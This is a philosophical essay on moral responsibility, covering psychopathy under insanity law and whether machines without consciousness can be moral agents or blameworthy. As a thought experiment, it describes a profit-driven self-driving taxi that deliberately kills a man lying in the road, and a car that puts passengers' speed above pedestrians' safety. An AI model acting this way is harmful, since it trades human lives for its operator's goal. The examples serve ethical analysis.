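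The table applies four standards to two pharmacists who kill on purpose and cannot feel guilt. The compassionate pharmacist pities people who suffer and is indignant when someone wrongs a colleague. The indifferent pharmacist reasons just as well, but has never been able to see anyone else's pain as a reason for anything.

| What responsibility requires | Compassionate pharmacist | Indifferent pharmacist |
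|---|---|---|
| General practical reasoning | Responsible | Responsible |
| Recognising other people's interests as reasons (Baxter) | Responsible | Not responsible for ignoring those interests |
| Feeling moral sentiments about oneself and others (Russell) | Partly impaired | Not fully responsible |
| Being able to feel guilt (Sepinwall) | Not blameworthy | Not blameworthy |

### Knowing and appreciating

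The English insanity test dates from the M'Naghten case of 1843. It excuses a defendant who had "a defect of reason, from disease of the mind" and therefore did not know the nature and quality of the act, or did not know that it was wrong. In 1952 an appeal court held that "wrong" meant contrary to law. The defendant, Windle, had given his suicidal wife a hundred aspirins and told the police he supposed they would hang him for it. He knew he had broken the law, so he had no insanity defence.

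Most psychopaths have no defence by that standard either. Baxter thinks one could make a strong case that the M'Naghten wording covers them, and suspects that courts have read it narrowly for practical reasons.

Section 4.01 of the Model Penal Code excuses people who, because of mental disease or defect, lacked substantial capacity to appreciate the criminality of their conduct or to conform it to the law. Appreciating that conduct is criminal requires more than knowing that it is. States that adopt the test may replace "criminality" with "wrongfulness". The choice of word matters because a psychopath may understand that murder is a crime without grasping why it is wrong or why that should matter to him.

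The Code then excludes "an abnormality manifested only by repeated criminal or otherwise antisocial conduct". Lawyers usually take this to rule out psychopathy, though the word "only" leaves room to argue that the exclusion doesn't cover someone whose condition also shows in shallow emotion. Godman and Jefferson report that most similar codes in other countries also leave psychopathy out of the insanity defence, and that courts often treat it as a reason for a harsher sentence.

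One old argument for the exclusion is that the diagnosis of psychopathy is circular. Barbara Wootton argued in 1959 that if doctors diagnose a man as a psychopath because of his crimes, the diagnosis cannot excuse those crimes. Baxter thinks Hare's checklist answers her argument because it identifies a type of personality without relying on a criminal record. This is only partly true, because the checklist counts juvenile crime.

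Sinnott-Armstrong wants courts to find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity, or on some similar ground, and to confine them in secure institutions that would manage and treat them. He thinks this would make prisons safer and might allow shorter sentences for other offenders, who are less likely than psychopaths to commit further crimes. But the proposal relies on his priming experiments, and a missing automatic reaction is doubtful evidence that someone fails to appreciate a wrong. Morse would also excuse people with severe psychopathy, but he expects few of them to plead insanity, because a convicted prisoner can hope for parole, whereas someone acquitted as insane would probably be confined indefinitely.

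Shoemaker argues that psychopaths can be criminally responsible without being morally responsible. Someone to whom morality means nothing can still understand the penalties and decide that a crime is not worth committing. Finlay suggests, partly to be contrary, that psychopaths might instead be morally responsible without being criminally responsible. They are often fearless and careless about their own futures, so threats of punishment may not be enough to deter them. It might then be unjust to punish them for crimes they could not avoid, but still fair to judge that they acted wrongly and have bad characters.

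Godman and Jefferson defend punishing most psychopaths without claiming to have settled what psychopaths deserve. Most psychopaths know how the law and other people classify what they do, and have at least a minimal grasp of why. Given this understanding, Godman and Jefferson think courts may also consider the need to affirm the community's rules and protect the public. They cite a review in which offenders with high psychopathy scores were three times as likely as other offenders to reoffend, and four times as likely to reoffend violently.

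Godman and Jefferson make a similar case for blaming psychopaths in everyday life. Programmes that taught parents to show approval and disapproval consistently have improved the behaviour of children with psychopathic traits, and treating such children as beyond help may make them worse. These are good reasons to express disapproval, but they don't show that anyone deserves blame. Parents also correct toddlers without thinking them culpable. Godman and Jefferson accept that people with the most extreme psychopathy may not be morally responsible.

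### The two pharmacists

The killing is attributable to both the compassionate pharmacist and the indifferent one. Each planned it, and it expresses how little the patient's life mattered to her compared with what she wanted. Nelkin would deny that the indifferent pharmacist was cruel, but even if "cruel" is the wrong word, we learn far more about the pharmacist from the killing than we learn about Psychlops from a meal.

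The compassionate pharmacist seems accountable as well. She knows what it is to treat someone's suffering as a reason against an act, because she has done so on other occasions. When the victim's husband resents her, he is asking for something she was able to give. Because she cannot feel guilt, she lacked one restraint that most people have, and Russell could say that this reduces her responsibility somewhat. But it is a weak excuse for a killing she planned, since her pity and her knowledge could both have stopped her. If Carlsson is right, she deserves to feel the pain of guilt, even though she never will.

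Whether the indifferent pharmacist is accountable depends on what resentment is. If it is mainly a demand, the husband is demanding something she cannot understand, and Watson is right to exempt her from it. If it is mainly a response to the attitude behind her act, Talbert is right that the husband may resent her as he would any other murderer. Ordinary resentment seems to be both, which may be why people find her case so hard to judge. The husband could reasonably be appalled by how little she valued his wife or child, or anyone else, but he would have no reason to expect her to be sorry.

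He is unlikely to know which of the two pharmacists he is dealing with. Neither will show real remorse, and the indifferent one may have learned to imitate pity. Godman and Jefferson think that when people can't tell whether a wrongdoer is a psychopath, they should err on the side of blame. But Shaw argues in *Legal Responsibility* that in criminal trials, a reasonable doubt about a psychopath's capacity for moral understanding should be enough to exempt them from punishment.

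## Can there be moral agency without consciousness?

People can wrong others by judging them. An inspector who carelessly accuses an innocent pharmacist owes her an apology. If the regulator's program made the same accusation, she would have as much to complain about, but it is less clear that she could blame the program. That depends on whether the program is a moral agent, roughly, something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. If no machine can be one, a human has to answer for every accusation a machine makes. Sparrow and Flenady's doubt that machines can assert anything rests on the same point.

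The indifferent pharmacist has never seen anyone else's pain as a reason for anything, but she feels pain herself. An unfeeling machine would lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. It might also lack phenomenal consciousness, which includes all felt experience, even neutral experiences such as seeing a square. Philosophers disagree about whether something could lack both and still be a moral agent.

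### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without being sad. Philosophers usually discuss zombies to argue about whether consciousness is physical, but Véliz (2021) asks in *Moral zombies* whether one could be a moral agent. Her moral zombies give to charity, betray people and protect the vulnerable just as humans do, but they feel no joy when they save a life or guilt when they take one. She thinks algorithms are moral zombies of a limited kind. They can choose between job candidates as people do, but they haven't developed passions for things like French comedies.

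Véliz argues that the autonomy morality requires is the ability to govern oneself by responding to reasons, and that algorithms lack it. A robot might carry a woman's shopping when it detects that she is struggling, but in Véliz's view it is only following an instruction. Her struggle is not a reason for the robot, which does not want to relieve her arms and does not know what aching arms feel like. Nor can an algorithm reject the purpose people have given it. For-profit colleges in the United States have used algorithms to find poor people who click on adverts for payday loans, and such an algorithm cannot question whether this is right or refuse to continue.

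A full zombie would appear to wonder, and might even resign, so it needs a different argument. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. For much the same reason, she denies that zombies are accountable. Accountable people recognise other people's claims on them, and she thinks this takes some sense of what it is like to be harmed. They need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But a machine that has never felt anything has no experience to draw on, and its values can be no more than "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight.

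Some of these examples are out of date. Véliz says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. Today a language model may refuse to help someone find poor people to sell loans to, then agree when the user explains that the list is for delivering free meals. She could reply that its training determined in advance which explanations it would accept. Her argument about the full zombie matters more because it does not depend on what current machines can do.

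She also warns that if people blame algorithms, those who design and use them will escape blame. Locking a robot in a cell would only be for show, because the robot does not value its freedom. Her warning is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it doesn't show that machines lack moral agency. A bank clerk is a moral agent, yet her employer may still be to blame for what it told her to do.

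### Semler's four capacities

Semler (2025), whose doctorate Véliz supervised, defends the opposite view in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. She asks readers to imagine that they are helping to build a robot that is a moral agent, but that nobody can make it conscious. She then describes four capacities the robot would need and argues that it could have each of them.

The robot would have to be able to act, which, on the standard theory, requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. Some theories define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler objects that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the wanting. This objection is weaker against the view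 that wanting something is being disposed to enjoy it, because a disposition can exist before the enjoyment does.

An unfeeling robot would also need moral concepts to be a moral agent. A toddler acts on purpose but is not a moral agent, because it does not yet have concepts such as wrongness. Pain looks like the hardest concept for the robot to acquire, but the robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. People also have to think about each other's pain without feeling it.

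Raffaele Rodogno argued that nobody can fully grasp wrongness without moral emotions. He compared someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw, but would miss the connections between colours and moods, which depend on how colours look. Semler answers that the woman can learn that blue makes people calm, and even why. He adds that missing a few such connections would not mean she lacked the concept of a colour.

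On Semler's account, an agent that responds to moral reasons must notice what is morally relevant, treat it as counting for or against an act, and be able to change its decision accordingly. A man would meet the first condition but not the second if he noticed that the quickest way home would mean injuring a bystander, yet didn't see this as a reason to take another route. Véliz thinks an agent must also feel the pull of a reason to act on it. Semler replies that people sometimes decide without feeling any pull, or against the strongest pull they feel. If we learned that someone had made a series of careful moral decisions without any feeling, we would not conclude that she had ignored the reasons.

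The last capacity is moral understanding. Semler relies on a list of abilities drawn up by her other supervisor, Alison Hills, and argues that none of them requires consciousness. An agent could work out what other people feel without sharing their feelings, and she thinks this would give it all the information it needed.

Véliz agrees with Hume that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. Semler can accept that something else is needed, since her robot could want other people to be well off without feeling anything. She suggests that the robot might even be less selfish than people, because getting what it wanted for itself would bring it no pleasure.

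### What a little pain might teach

Véliz and Semler agree that people can understand hardships they have not been through. Semler points out that a man can understand the importance of what women face at work, and that people can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without being able to imagine its suffering. She concludes that what matters is knowing that someone was hurt, and perhaps how badly. But Véliz could accept these examples, because the people in them have all felt pain themselves. Semler acknowledges this, and admits that her claim is partly speculative because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness.

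She then asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough to understand why causing it is wrong, and why having felt some pain would help anyone understand the rest of morality.

The second demand is hard to meet. If a pharmacist reads her neighbour's prescription records out of curiosity and he never finds out, she has wronged him even though he feels no pain. It is difficult to see how having once burned a hand would help anyone understand why. Véliz might say that privacy matters because people care about it, and that something that has never cared about anything cannot grasp this. In that case the machine needs to be able to care, and the question is again whether caring has to be felt.

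Véliz has a better answer to the first demand. An unfeeling machine presumably knows that pain is bad from what people have said. In this it resembles Hills's Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend told her. The machine could understand much of what follows from pain being bad and still take it on trust that pain is bad. But most people couldn't explain why pain is bad much beyond saying "it hurts", so it is debatable whether feeling pain gives them an explanation that the machine lacks or only an acquaintance with what they are explaining.

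The zombie thought experiment does little to settle whether moral agency requires consciousness. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed somebody, knows that it did wrong, can say why, and offers compensation. She sees no reason to deny that it is responsible. But a reader who agrees with Véliz will not grant that the zombie knows it did wrong. Similarly, only someone who already thinks that responding to a reason requires feeling will deny that the zombie stepped off the woman's foot because it was hurting her.

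Semler's argument does not imply that today's machines are moral agents. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that existing AI systems have no mental states, so they do not act intentionally, and that they have only minimal moral competence. She also thinks it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to them, however accurate they are, because doing so turns what should have been a moral action into mere behaviour. Judge Joe would be doing this, since he passes whatever sentence the program recommends. Future unfeeling machines might be full moral agents and still be unsuitable for some roles. In her article, she says that anyone who objects to such a machine passing sentence would have to explain what consciousness contributes to sentencing.

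### Emotions known through words

In a book of letters published in 1981, Jack Henry Abbott, a prisoner diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote that he knew a whole spectrum of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". Nerantzi (2025) begins *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* with his account and asks what is right in the popular comparison between psychopaths and AI. The resemblance is easy to see, since a language model has also learned about remorse from text.

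Nerantzi compares AI agents designed to achieve a goal as efficiently as possible with psychopaths who lack empathy and remorse but are self-controlled and plan well. Both lack moral emotions and are good at finding means to their ends. But psychopaths are conscious and could in principle feel guilt, whereas there is not enough evidence that AI feels anything.

Comparing AI with psychopaths is most useful as a test of consistency. Most writers deny that AI can be criminally responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions. Yet criminal courts convict psychopaths whom psychologists describe as lacking the same emotions. Nerantzi argues that if responsibility requires moral emotions, the law has a reason to widen the insanity defence. If it doesn't require them, their absence is not enough to exempt a machine, though the machine may be exempt because it lacks something else.

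Many people can pass this test without changing their minds, because they can exempt machines for not being sentient and still blame psychopaths, who are sentient. Véliz is consistent too, because she thinks psychopaths are not full moral agents either. The argument is a problem only for people who exempt machines for lacking remorse but blame humans who lack it. It also relies on studies of psychopaths' emotional and moral deficits, and other researchers have failed to replicate some of those studies.

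Abbott's report is a poor guide to what a machine could know. He said he lacked only some emotions, and he had presumably been angry and afraid. When he read about remorse, he could compare it with feelings he had known, which a machine with no feelings could not do.

Today's language models aren't much like cold calculators either. The models in the kidney study mostly favored a lottery on grounds of fairness, and those in the punishment game gave up points to punish strangers. A trading program fits the comparison better, but even it serves its owner's interests rather than its own.

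### The ruthless taxi

A machine might be blameworthy in one sense without being a full moral agent. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some machines are blameworthy in the attributability sense, and they compare two taxi drivers to show why. Travis cares only about profit. One dark night he finds a man lying in a lane too narrow to drive round him. Stopping or turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so Travis runs him over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also profit, detects a man in the same position, makes the same calculation and does the same thing. Travis is plainly ruthless, and Altehenger, Menges and Schulte think Tesber lacks good will in the same way.

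They use Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory that someone is blameworthy for an act if they did it because they lacked a desire for what is right or good. Here that is the desire not to kill people, so Tesber can be blameworthy under this theory only if it can have desires. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to want something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. If a man's dance partner smiles when he steps correctly, and her smiles make him more likely to repeat the step, then he wants her to smile. Many AI systems learn in this way. If Tesber becomes more likely to repeat whatever increased its profits, then on this theory it wants profit, whether or not it feels anything.

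The missing desire must also explain what Tesber did. Altehenger and colleagues say that an absence explains an event only if the missing thing could easily have been there and would have made a difference. A lack of rain can explain why crops failed, but aliens not bringing eternal life to Earth cannot. An engineer could easily have given Tesber a desire not to kill people, and Tesber would then have stopped. The researchers think dogs and toddlers are not to blame for what they do, because biology prevents them from having such a desire, so its absence does not explain their behavior.

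This is an odd way to distinguish Tesber from a dog, because if an engineer could easily have changed the taxi, that sounds like a reason to blame the engineer. The condition might also excuse the indifferent pharmacist, if she could not easily have come to care about other people. Altehenger and colleagues allow that Tesber's designers may be to blame as well. They could also drop the condition, since they don't think their view would fail if some animals turned out to be blameworthy in this limited sense.

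They have a better reply to Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who argue that robots cannot be responsible because other people designed their characters. A bad upbringing may have made Travis ruthless, which might make it unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless. Similarly, Tesber could be ruthless even if an engineer made it so.

If Altehenger and colleagues are right, people may fittingly disapprove of Tesber and judge it ruthless. They do not claim that it deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. The program that accused the innocent pharmacist might be careless in the same sense, but any apology to her would have to come from someone else. They also assume that a machine can have desires and ill will without sentience. Véliz denies this, and they do not defend it against her in detail.

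### Why blame a machine?

Blaming a machine might be worthwhile even if the machine is not blameworthy. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask which purposes blame could still serve if its target were a machine. They do not think it could serve retribution, because blame probably cannot hurt a machine, and they also doubt that hurting the guilty is good in itself. But a machine might learn from blame, perhaps even better than people do, since it would not give in to temptation afterwards or try to shift the blame to someone else.

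Blame can also be useful when its target learns nothing. Suppose a self-driving car puts its passengers' speed ahead of pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who condemn it are protesting the danger and showing one another that they care about safety. Altehenger and Menges point out that people still condemn American slaveholders, who are long dead.

People condemn slaveholders partly for having been responsible for what they did, so the comparison with them is less helpful than it looks. If the car has no more will than a falling tree, pedestrians can still protest that it is dangerous, but they have more reason to address the manufacturer. Altehenger and Menges claim only that we have some reason to blame machines. Other reasons might outweigh it, such as the risk that designers will escape blame.

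### How readily people blame machines

That risk appeared in an experiment by Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart, "Playing the Blame Game with Robots" (2021). They asked 347 people about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new kind of fertiliser. Participants were willing to blame the system, but how willing they were depended strongly on whether they thought it had known about the danger. They were more likely to think so when the story described a more sophisticated system. The results also suggested that more blame shifted from the human user to the system as the system became more sophisticated.

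In "Guilty Artificial Minds" (2021), Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people a story in which a human, a group or a robot knowingly risked causing serious harm. People judged the act about equally wrong, and the agent about equally blameworthy, in all three cases. The researchers also let participants say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a loose sense, as when we say a satnav "thinks" a road is open, but participants were generally unwilling to do so.

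The participants also blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not, whereas people usually blame each other more when harm happens. Stuart and Kneer suggest that the participants may have sensed the danger of letting the humans involved escape blame.

By contrast, Gabriel Lima and colleagues found in 2021 that people in their studies wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm but did not credit them with mental states. The participants also did not expect the punishment to deter anyone or achieve retribution. People may therefore want to punish a machine without believing it has the kind of mind that could deserve punishment.

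Such studies can show how people respond to machines in short stories, but people can be wrong about who is to blame. Researchers can write a story in which a robot knows about a risk, but philosophers disagree about whether a real machine could know this in the way that matters for responsibility. The drop in blame after a bad outcome is another reason for caution. The robot had the same information whether or not harm followed, so something other than its state of mind must have affected the ratings.

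Public attitudes would count for more if being responsible depended only on how a community treats someone. Nerantzi finds a version of this idea behind some arguments for holding psychopaths and AI agents criminally responsible. On this view, a community decides whom to hold to its rules according to what is socially useful, so courts do not have to find out whether a defendant has the right inner properties. But courts in medieval Europe tried pigs for killing children, and few people now think the pigs were guilty. A legislature could make AI systems criminally liable, as many have done with companies, but that would not settle whether the program had wronged the wrongly accused pharmacist or whether her complaint was really against the people who deployed it.
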